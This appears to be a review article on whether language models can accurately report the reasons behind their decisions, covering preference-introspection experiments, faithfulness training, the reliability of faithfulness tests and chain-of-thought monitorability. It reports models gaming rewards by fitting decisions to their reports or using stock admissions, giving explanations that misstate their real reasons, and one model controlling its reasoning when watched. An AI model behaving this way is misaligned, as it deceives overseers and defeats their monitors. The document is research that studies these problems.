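Suppose, in an invented example, that Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and +20 for floor area. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A scores 1.0 for ceiling height and 0.5 for area, while condo B scores 0.2 and 0.3. If the condos are equal on everything else, the totals are −50 and −6, so Macbeth picks B, the smaller condo with the lower ceilings. Most people like high ceilings, so a model that guessed Macbeth's weights from common sense would get the ceiling height weight badly wrong.

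Plunkett and colleagues trained both models on 5,000 choices, 50 by each agent. The training examples never mentioned the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each agent, and a regression on these choices gave the weights the models were using. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had learned most of the preferences.

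To get the reports, the researchers gave the models ten more decisions per agent, asked only how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and averaged the ten answers. Every choice and every report took place in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't work out the weights from their earlier choices.

The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights used. The third column shows reports from the models before any training on the agents' choices.

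| Preferences | Model | Original model | After training on choices | After training on reports too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instilled at random | GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Instilled at random | GPT-4o mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Not instilled | GPT-4o | | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Not instilled | GPT-4o mini | | 0.40 | 0.70 |

In the first experiment, the original models' reports were almost unrelated to the instilled weights, so the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 must come from something the models learned from the choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature.

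The second experiment added training on correct reports. The researchers trained the models on reports for 50 of the agents and asked them about the other 50, then swapped the two halves and repeated the process. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

The third experiment used 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models had no examples of these agents' choices and relied on their own assumptions. Training on reports about the original agents also raised the correlations for these agents.

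This last result is weaker evidence than the others because common sense could have produced both the choices and the reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) suggests this explanation for a similar match in models without instilled preferences. Training on reports may have taught GPT-4o to put ordinary assumptions about cereal into the right numerical form. Still, the models can't have got these answers by memorising the original agents' weights.

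### What a correlation of 0.74 leaves out

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. At 0.74, the reported weights account for about 55% of the variation in the weights in use, compared with 29% at 0.54. If the weights followed a bell curve centred on zero, a correlation of 0.74 would also mean that about 23% of the reports had the wrong sign. For roughly one attribute in each set of five, the model would report a preference for something it avoids, or the reverse. This is only a rough guide because the intended weights were spread evenly, and most of the wrong signs would be on attributes that hardly mattered.

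Some of the gap comes from the experimental setup. Estimates of five weights from fifty choices are noisy, which lowers the correlation even for a perfect report. The correct reports used in training also contained the intended weights, not the weights the models had learned. A model that reported the intended weights perfectly would therefore have scored only 0.84 or 0.87.

Plunkett and colleagues did this deliberately, because they didn't want the training to work just by teaching the models to report their departures from the intended weights. Those departures probably reflected common sense, such as a lingering preference for larger condos. The drawback of this approach is that the training rewarded a description of the agent that differed slightly from the model's own behaviour.

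### How accurately people report their weights

Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with people. For people, they cite a highest observed correlation of about 0.80, from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant in that study made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine attributes, and then rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices".

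The researchers estimated the weights from the choices, allowing for people who simplified the task by using only one attribute or by weighting several equally. They then calculated a correlation across the nine attributes for each person. Between 235 and 251 people remained in each study after exclusions.

| Study | Average correlation per person | Average without people who used one attribute | Pooled coefficient |
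|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, and most of them got a correlation close to 1 just by naming it. The last column is a standardised regression coefficient estimated from everyone's attributes together. It is the closer comparison because the figures for GPT-4o also pool attributes across agents. By that measure, the models trained on reports did about as well as people. Before that training, the models were close to the human result for films.

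The tasks were quite different, though. People reported their own preferences from memory after making the choices, while the models reported preferences they had learned for 100 invented agents. People could also have inferred their attribute weights from the choices they remembered making.

Morris and colleagues tested that possibility by showing each participant's choices to another person, who was paid according to how accurately they identified the weights. These observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't infer from the choices alone. Morris and colleagues consider introspection a plausible explanation but don't claim to have proved it.

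### Looking inward or a learned habit

A model that accurately reports Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings might draw on the same stored preference that drives its choices. Or training on the choices might have created two separate tendencies, one to choose condos with low ceilings and one to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them. Both explanations would produce the same correlation between reports and choices, but under the second, a later change to how the model chooses would not change its reports.

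Plunkett and colleagues leave the question open. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* defines introspection as "privileged, causal self-consistency" between a model's explanations and its mechanisms or behaviour. The correlations show consistency, but not that the preference behind the choices caused the reports. Morris and Plunkett call this problem "causal bypassing". According to *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b*, a post about a failed attempt to repeat a different test, they argue that most tests of introspection can't rule it out.

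Atkinson and colleagues looked for an answer inside newer, open models. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the choices of 100 characters. Models of every size learned the preferences well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended attribute weights and the ones they used, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report them. After training, the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were negatively correlated with the attribute weights they used. Plunkett worked on this study as well as the earlier one, so it isn't an independent replication.

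A separate training run of the 32-billion-parameter model shows that the ability to report a preference can develop after the preference itself. The first column of figures comes from a copy of the model saved early in training (checkpoint 1000) and the second from a later copy (checkpoint 3000). Neither copy was trained on reports.

| Correlation | Early copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use with intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
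| Reported weights with weights in use | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The researchers then removed the effects of training from one layer after another. The results suggested that the later copy stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than the first copy did. Atkinson and colleagues think the network can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the existing language machinery to use it. A second experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model could not report its preferences accurately after ordinary training, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

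They also estimated how much each part of the trained component contributed to choices and to reports. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate reports.

This is some evidence against two separate habits, since accurate reports seem to rely partly on the same components as the choices. But all the accurate models came from the later copy and all the inaccurate ones from the early copy, so some other difference between the copies might explain part of the gap. In the Gemma-4 family, the 31-billion-parameter model also learned to report accurately and stored its preferences early, but without the delay seen in Qwen3.

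### Rewarding a model for mentioning what changed its answer

Few models have preferences that someone chose at random, so other researchers train on influences they can detect from outside the model. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert words into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he did it to be helpful. If adding that he "secretly" stayed late changes the answer to wanting to take credit, the model's explanation should mention the secrecy.

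The reward depends on whether the explanation mentions the insertion:

reward = 1 if the answer changed and the explanation mentions the insertion, or if neither happened

reward = 0 otherwise

Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters. Each training question contained an insertion, either a single word or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A. The insertion changed the answer in only half the questions, so a model that always mentioned it would earn the reward only half the time.

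The measure of success was the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. This correlation was near zero before training. After training, on new questions from the training datasets, it reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen with inserted words, and 0.664 and 0.607 with inserted opinions. If explanations omit influential insertions as often as they mention ones that had no influence, a correlation of 0.664 means that the explanation is right about the insertion 83% of the time.

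The skill carried over to datasets the models hadn't trained on, where the best correlation was 0.691. But the paper also gives 0.664, 0.607 and 0.691 as results for a different test, so some of these figures may be copying errors.

In that other test, the models learned to answer much more accurately when asked, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their decision. Their explanations still didn't mention the insertions, so a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it.

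Training a model to disclose one kind of influence also did little to help it disclose the other. Llama reached a correlation of 0.178 on opinions after training only on inserted words, but training it on opinions did not help with inserted words. Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction.

### Reasoning that lets another model predict the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps someone predict what the model would do in a different case. They add a cue to a two-choice question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. The reasoning passes if a second model, the simulator, correctly predicts from the question, reasoning and answer how the first model would answer without the cue.

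When the reasoning fails, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites it to state the cue's influence openly, with up to ten attempts to pass the simulator's check. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Examples count five times as much if the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right, or from right to wrong.

The main measure combines two rates so that a model can't do well by always admitting influence:

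score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

On a set of logic questions, training gpt-oss-120b raised the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. On general-knowledge questions, the combined score rose by about 35 points. Instructions helped much less than training. Describing the test in the prompt raised a large Qwen3 model's score by 11 points, compared with about 36 after training.

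The gains carried over to new subjects. The table shows the combined scores of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, which trained only on general-knowledge questions.

| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 51.0% | 79.1% |
| Science | 54.7% | 89.8% |
| Everyday ethics | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| Medical exams | 24.7% | 71.8% |

The training also worked for persuasive cues that the models had never seen, but not for cues that argued against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Even when Qwen3 was trained on cues against an answer, its score on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.

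Hase and Potts also used more varied changes to the questions, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". On these, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and not at all on general-knowledge questions. On two of the four other datasets, the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, not its reasoning. Training on cues didn't improve results on these varied changes, and training on the varied changes didn't improve results on cues.

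A further experiment suggests one reason for the difference. When the cue appeared only in the second question, the model had to predict which cue to discuss, and often discussed the wrong one. Attribute-based decisions may pose the same problem. A model choosing between two drugs can describe the influence of a price it has been given, but it can't anticipate every detail that might have changed its choice.

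### Passing the test without an accurate report

A model can earn these rewards by changing its decisions to fit its reports. In Hase and Potts's method, a model that says a cue influenced its answer is correct only if the cue changed the answer, so it could make more of these admissions true by letting more cues change its answers. They found that counting the most informative examples more than five times could increase the cues' influence. When those examples were counted five times, the influence stayed roughly constant in the larger models.

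Cheah and colleagues face a related problem because they measured only once, before training, which insertions were influential. If the model's decisions later drift towards those measurements, its score can rise even if its explanations don't improve. The researchers didn't measure this drift or check whether the models' answers became less accurate. Changing decisions to fit the written reasons is sometimes the aim, as it was when Somov and colleagues trained models to follow edited rubrics. But it would mislead a developer who wants to learn about a model's existing priorities.

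A model could also learn wording that passes the test. Hase and Potts give the example of a woman who ate her husband's last donut and thinks it was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called it minor and agreed with her. After training, it first argued that she was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer it had given before training.

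The new reasoning correctly indicates that the model would have answered differently without her opinion, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. The rewritten training examples contained such admissions because the researchers had asked for them, and the reward depends only on the simulator's prediction. However, the good results with new cues and subjects suggest that the model learned more than a few stock admissions.

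The reward used by Cheah and colleagues is even narrower. An explanation that correctly mentions "secretly" earns the full reward even if every other reason in it is invented. Their models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they reported no influence, which left less room for the other attributes that mattered. The models did not copy more of the question to ensure a mention.

Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider training on the chain of thought unsafe for the most advanced models because it could encourage deception. They propose training models on separate reports about their decisions instead. They hope this will also make the chain of thought more faithful, but they haven't tested whether it does.

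Their second experiment rules out the simplest shortcut, memorising the correct reports, because the models had to report weights for agents whose correct reports they had never seen. A harder test would instil new random weights after the training on reports. A model that had learned to base its reports on its preferences should then report the new weights without further training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues use a related design. They implant different behaviours, such as downplaying medical problems, in separate copies of a model, then train a small add-on to make the copies report them. Because each copy has a different behaviour, the add-on can't succeed by learning a single answer.

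## How far can the tests of faithfulness be trusted?

Plunkett and colleagues could check their models' reports against attribute weights they had chosen themselves. Nobody knows the true weights for an ordinary chatbot, so in almost every test of faithfulness, researchers infer how the model decided from how it behaves. They usually change something and see whether the answer changes. Even a careful experiment of this kind can lead them to misjudge an explanation, and the likely mistake depends on what they change.

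### What each kind of test can get wrong

One common test inserts a random word into the question, as Cheah and colleagues did in training. If the word changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation fails. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, point out that an explanation passes automatically when the answer stays the same, which happened in 10% to 70% of cases with the chat models they tested. An unchanged answer shows that the word didn't distract the model, but not why the model chose that answer. A model could also pass by copying the whole question into every explanation.

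Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests with planted hints work only on models that still fall for the hints, and that newer models do so less often. Tests that change one attribute at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of attributes, such as an age that counts against a patient only when her blood pressure is also high. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' concept edits to breast cancer records, some of the edited records described medically inconsistent patients, and a model's answers about such patients may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

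If researchers edit the reasoning instead, the model must continue from text it would not have written. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) note in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* that reasoning cut off in the middle is unlike the text a model normally processes. The model's confidence may therefore drop because the text is unusual, even if its answer didn't depend on the missing part. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, as it was when Somov and colleagues edited rubrics.

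Fitted weights avoid strange inputs, but they assume the decision has a particular form. Suppose a model never picks a drug with low safety, and otherwise ignores safety and picks the more effective drug. A regression that counts differences in levels gives the step from low to medium safety the same weight as the step from medium to high. It can therefore wrongly attribute a choice between a drug with medium safety and one with high safety to the difference in safety. Freedman and Toni's version, which has separate weights for one-level and two-level differences, has the same problem because both steps are one level. Their edits to 314 mismatched cases are a better safeguard, since they don't depend on the regression being right.

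### Trying the tests on known reasons

Researchers can check a faithfulness test on cases where they know why a model gave its answer. Zaman and Srivastava created such cases by putting false facts in the prompt. For example, two copies of a model are asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The first is told that she is a researcher, and the second that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

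They generated a faithful and an unfaithful explanation for each question and gave both to the same copy. A test succeeds on a pair if it scores the faithful explanation higher, so guessing would succeed half the time. They tried seven tests on two models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. The table gives each test's lowest and highest success rate across the eight combinations of model and task.

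| Test | What it measures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Effect of cutting the reasoning short | 28.6% | 75.2% |
| Filler tokens | Effect of replacing the reasoning with dots | 26.6% | 82.4% |
| Adding mistakes | Effect of inserting errors into the reasoning | 40.5% | 59.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Effect of rewording the reasoning | 50.9% | 60.9% |
| CC-SHAP | Whether the same input words matter to the answer and the reasoning | 31.8% | 93.9% |
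| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Word insertion | Whether the explanation mentions an inserted word | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, but it clearly beat guessing in only five of the eight combinations, and never by more than 11 points. Other tests did well on one model and badly on the other. On fact-checking, the dots test picked the faithful explanation 82.4% of the time for Qwen and 28.0% for Gemma. Lanham and colleagues introduced the first four tests in the table, and their results and much later work depend on these tests.

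The figures near zero reflect ties, not a systematic preference for the wrong explanation. Simulatability and word insertion give yes-or-no results, so they often score both explanations the same, which Zaman and Srivastava count as a failure. Early answering had the same problem on Qwen's fact-checking. It succeeded 3.0% of the time when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 75.2% when it measured how much the model's confidence changed.

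The known reasons are also not fully certain, because editing a false fact into a model may not work. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did for fact-checking, but did so less than half the time for analogies. The analogy results, which include CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores, are therefore hard to interpret. The edits worked better for multi-step reasoning. No test clearly beat guessing on those tasks, though 200 examples are too few to detect a small advantage.

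Zaman and Srivastava did not try the methods designed for attributes, such as the rubric edits of Somov and colleagues or Freedman and Toni's regressions. Those methods also use hundreds of decisions, and a test that is only slightly better than guessing on one explanation can still give a useful average. Averaging can't help when a test ranks the wrong explanation higher most of the time, as the dots test did for Gemma on two of the four tasks.

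### Deciding whether an explanation mentions an influence

Even when researchers know that a hint changed an answer, they need a way to decide whether the explanation acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the 10,276 answers in *Lie to Me* that had switched to the hinted option. The first method searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then sent any reasoning that matched no pattern to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case. The table shows how often each method found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

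| Model | Word search | Word search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models for faithfulness by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet's judgement, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth by the panel method and third by Sonnet's judgement. Chen and colleagues used another classifier, different prompts and a different version of the model when they reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

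The gap was widest for hints that appealed to an opinion, where the panel method counted 97.3% of cases as acknowledged and Sonnet counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the panel method found an acknowledgement, and in two cases only Sonnet did. The panel and Sonnet received the same instructions, which asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so the instructions don't explain the gap. But the panel method counted any reasoning that matched a pattern as faithful without sending it to the panel. Reasoning that included "the professor suggested B, but I should check" would pass even if the rest of it gave other grounds for B.

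Sonnet's standard is better for judging whether an explanation gives the real reason. That doesn't make 69.7% the correct figure, because Young compared the classifiers with each other and not with human labels. The word-search results also contain an error somewhere, because they average about 82% across the types of hint, but the overall figure is 74.4%. The breakdowns for the panel method and Sonnet match their overall figures.

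The same choice affects studies of attributes. Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 unmentioned biases, but their filter counted a dismissal as a mention, and they might have found more if it had not.

### Explanations that help predict other answers

Mayne and colleagues avoid the question of what counts as a mention. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model's answer is that a patient probably has heart disease, and the main reason given is her age. An observer who reads this should expect a different answer about a much younger patient with the same symptoms, and might not expect it without the explanation.

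As in the training method of Hase and Potts, the observer is a second language model, here called the predictor. It predicts the first model's answer to the similar case twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

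For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This is an improvement of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the gain is 34.7%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Each similar case was a real entry in the same dataset, so they didn't need a language model to invent altered questions. The cases in a pair differed in at most two attributes, which let the researchers test combinations as well. The results are averages over five predictors.

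| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Explanations that misled every predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

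All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest models had the lowest gains, but beyond a modest size the commercial models showed no clear trend, and more reasoning effort made little difference. Random variation in a model's answers limits the achievable gain. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have gained 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for predictions based on the model's explanations.

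About 7% of the frontier models' explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, compared with about 15% for the smallest models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The women survived both times, which the stated principle can't explain. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

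In the income predictions, though, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, and about equally common whether or not they differed in protected characteristics (race, sex or age). Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant attributes and are not hiding social bias.

The averages hide large differences between subjects. The gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where all the Gemma models had negative gains. Gemma 3 12B's was −30.4%, so its explanations made its moral choices harder to predict. A good result on medical records therefore doesn't carry over to systems that compare answers on care or fairness.

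### Where the gain comes from

An explanation might help a predictor without containing anything only the model could know. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. In all five families, the gain from the model's own explanations was larger, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This was true even in the Gemma family, which writes no hidden reasoning, so access to hidden reasoning can't be the whole cause.

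This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some self-knowledge, but only a small amount. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9% and borrowed ones gave 31.7%. Across the five families, borrowed explanations gave 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own. Most of the gain therefore comes from sensible reasons for the answer, which a capable outsider can supply.

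Part of the gain also comes from correcting the predictors' bias towards predicting too many changed answers. Without explanations, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the model kept its answer, and explanations cut this to 18.2%. The two strongest predictors had less of this bias, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different baseline, so the bias doesn't account for the whole gain.

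### Predictive, faithful or useful to a monitor

An explanation can help people predict a model's decisions and still be false. For example, a lender's model might reject people from certain postcodes and always give low income as the reason. If most people in those postcodes have low incomes, anyone who believes the explanation will predict most of the decisions correctly. Only a test that included high earners from the same postcodes, or low earners from elsewhere, would show that the explanation is false. Mayne and colleagues took their comparison cases from real data, which keeps the cases plausible, but attributes that usually occur together will often occur together in those cases too.

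A faithful explanation can also fail to help a monitor, a person or program that checks a model's work for a particular problem. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to detect the problem more accurately than a simple baseline. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the explanation. For example, an accurate account of how a model analysed code is of little use to a monitor that can't tell whether the analysis is right.

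They tested this with an open DeepSeek model that looked for security flaws in code. The monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models, which was given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses, the jury gave the right verdict (correct, partly correct or incorrect) 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the DeepSeek model wrote that hidden null characters could make a program underestimate the space it needed. The jury accepted this unanimously, but the functions involved all stop at the same null character, so the flaw doesn't exist.

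The evidence that the DeepSeek model's reasoning was faithful is weaker. Li and colleagues found a pattern in the network's internal activity that accompanied statements identifying a flaw. Removing it changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They accept that this doesn't fully establish faithfulness. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor failed despite having all the relevant information, but we don't know that the reasoning it was monitoring was faithful.

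A monitor can also succeed even when the model's reasoning is unfaithful. Li and colleagues asked the same DeepSeek model exam questions with a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. In all 22 test cases, a monitor that had the correct answers identified whether the claim had changed the model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the reasoning was faithful. A company that uses attribute scores to catch unsafe recommendations could likewise have a monitor that works because the recommendations themselves look unsafe.

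### What internal evidence adds

Researchers with access to a network can change its internal activity directly, which shows what the computation depends on. Yeo and colleagues did this with activation patching. In one of their examples, the model is told that two girls are hanging tinsel in a room with blue curtains, and it has to say whether it follows that they are in a room with red curtains. The correct answer is no, but it becomes yes when the researchers change "blue" to "red" in the description.

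The test runs the model on the original and changed versions of the input and saves its internal activity from the original. It then reruns the changed version, replacing the activity at one word and one layer of the network with the saved activity. If this makes the original answer more probable again, that location carried information the answer depended on. Repeating this for every layer and every word from the change onwards gives a map of the locations that mattered to the answer. A second map shows how much replacing the activity at each location restores the probability of the explanation's words. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 when they have the same pattern and around 0 when they are unrelated.

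Yeo and colleagues tested six Gemma 2 models on 100 examples from each of three datasets. The table shows the scores on common-sense questions for the models with only basic training and the versions trained further as chatbots.

| Size | Basic model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 9 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The chat models scored higher than the basic models, but their prompts also lacked the three solved examples that the basic models had. CC-SHAP, which makes a similar comparison using only the input words, gave very different results. The 9-billion-parameter chat model scored 0.89 on CC-SHAP and the 27-billion-parameter one scored 0.15, while their patching scores were about equal.

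Patching gives more direct evidence about the computation than a changed answer does, but similar maps don't show that an explanation is true. One model correctly answered no to the question about the curtains and explained that the sentence gave information about the girls and the tree, "not about the curtains' color". This explanation is false, since the sentence says that the curtains are blue. It still scored 0.74, far above the averages in the table, because the answer and the explanation depended on much the same locations.

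The results are also hard to translate into named attributes. A map might show that layer 12 matters at the word "dosage", but the activity there could carry information about safety, efficacy or only the topic. It may also come from other words, because information moves between words as it passes through the layers. In a table of drugs, a researcher could change the safety rating and then patch. This is harder for the care shown in a paragraph of advice, because no single word expresses it and the method requires the replacement to have the same number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) as the original.

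Li and colleagues ran seven patching analyses to find where the expert's false endorsement acted on the DeepSeek model. One scan found promising locations, but they failed further tests. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may have missed it. The model mentioned the endorsement in 73% of a selected set of its reasoning texts, but the researchers could not establish whether those mentions described how the endorsement had influenced the model.

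### What developers report

Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" (quoted by Mayne and colleagues). Developers now report more. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed the public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and rated the disclosure on faithfulness as partial for all three. None reports a full set of tests, and their results are hard to compare because their methods differ.

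Anthropic now includes a score for unfaithful thinking in its automated audits. According to Davies and Bearman, the problem appears consistently but is declining in Anthropic's more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios and substantially harder to monitor. Astra is also better at controlling its written reasoning when it knows it is being monitored. This ability would make it easier for the model to hide things, but it isn't evidence that the model does so. Google DeepMind has published research on faithfulness but doesn't report it systematically in its safety reports. It described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though still legible.

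Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish results from several kinds of test for each major model, before and after the later stages of training. The tests would include hints, edits to the reasoning and rewording, because each detects a different kind of unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava found that some of these tests performed close to chance on smaller models, so a developer would first need to show that they work on its own model. The recommendations also cover only the chain of thought, so a developer could follow all of them without checking whether a model's attribute scores determine its decisions.
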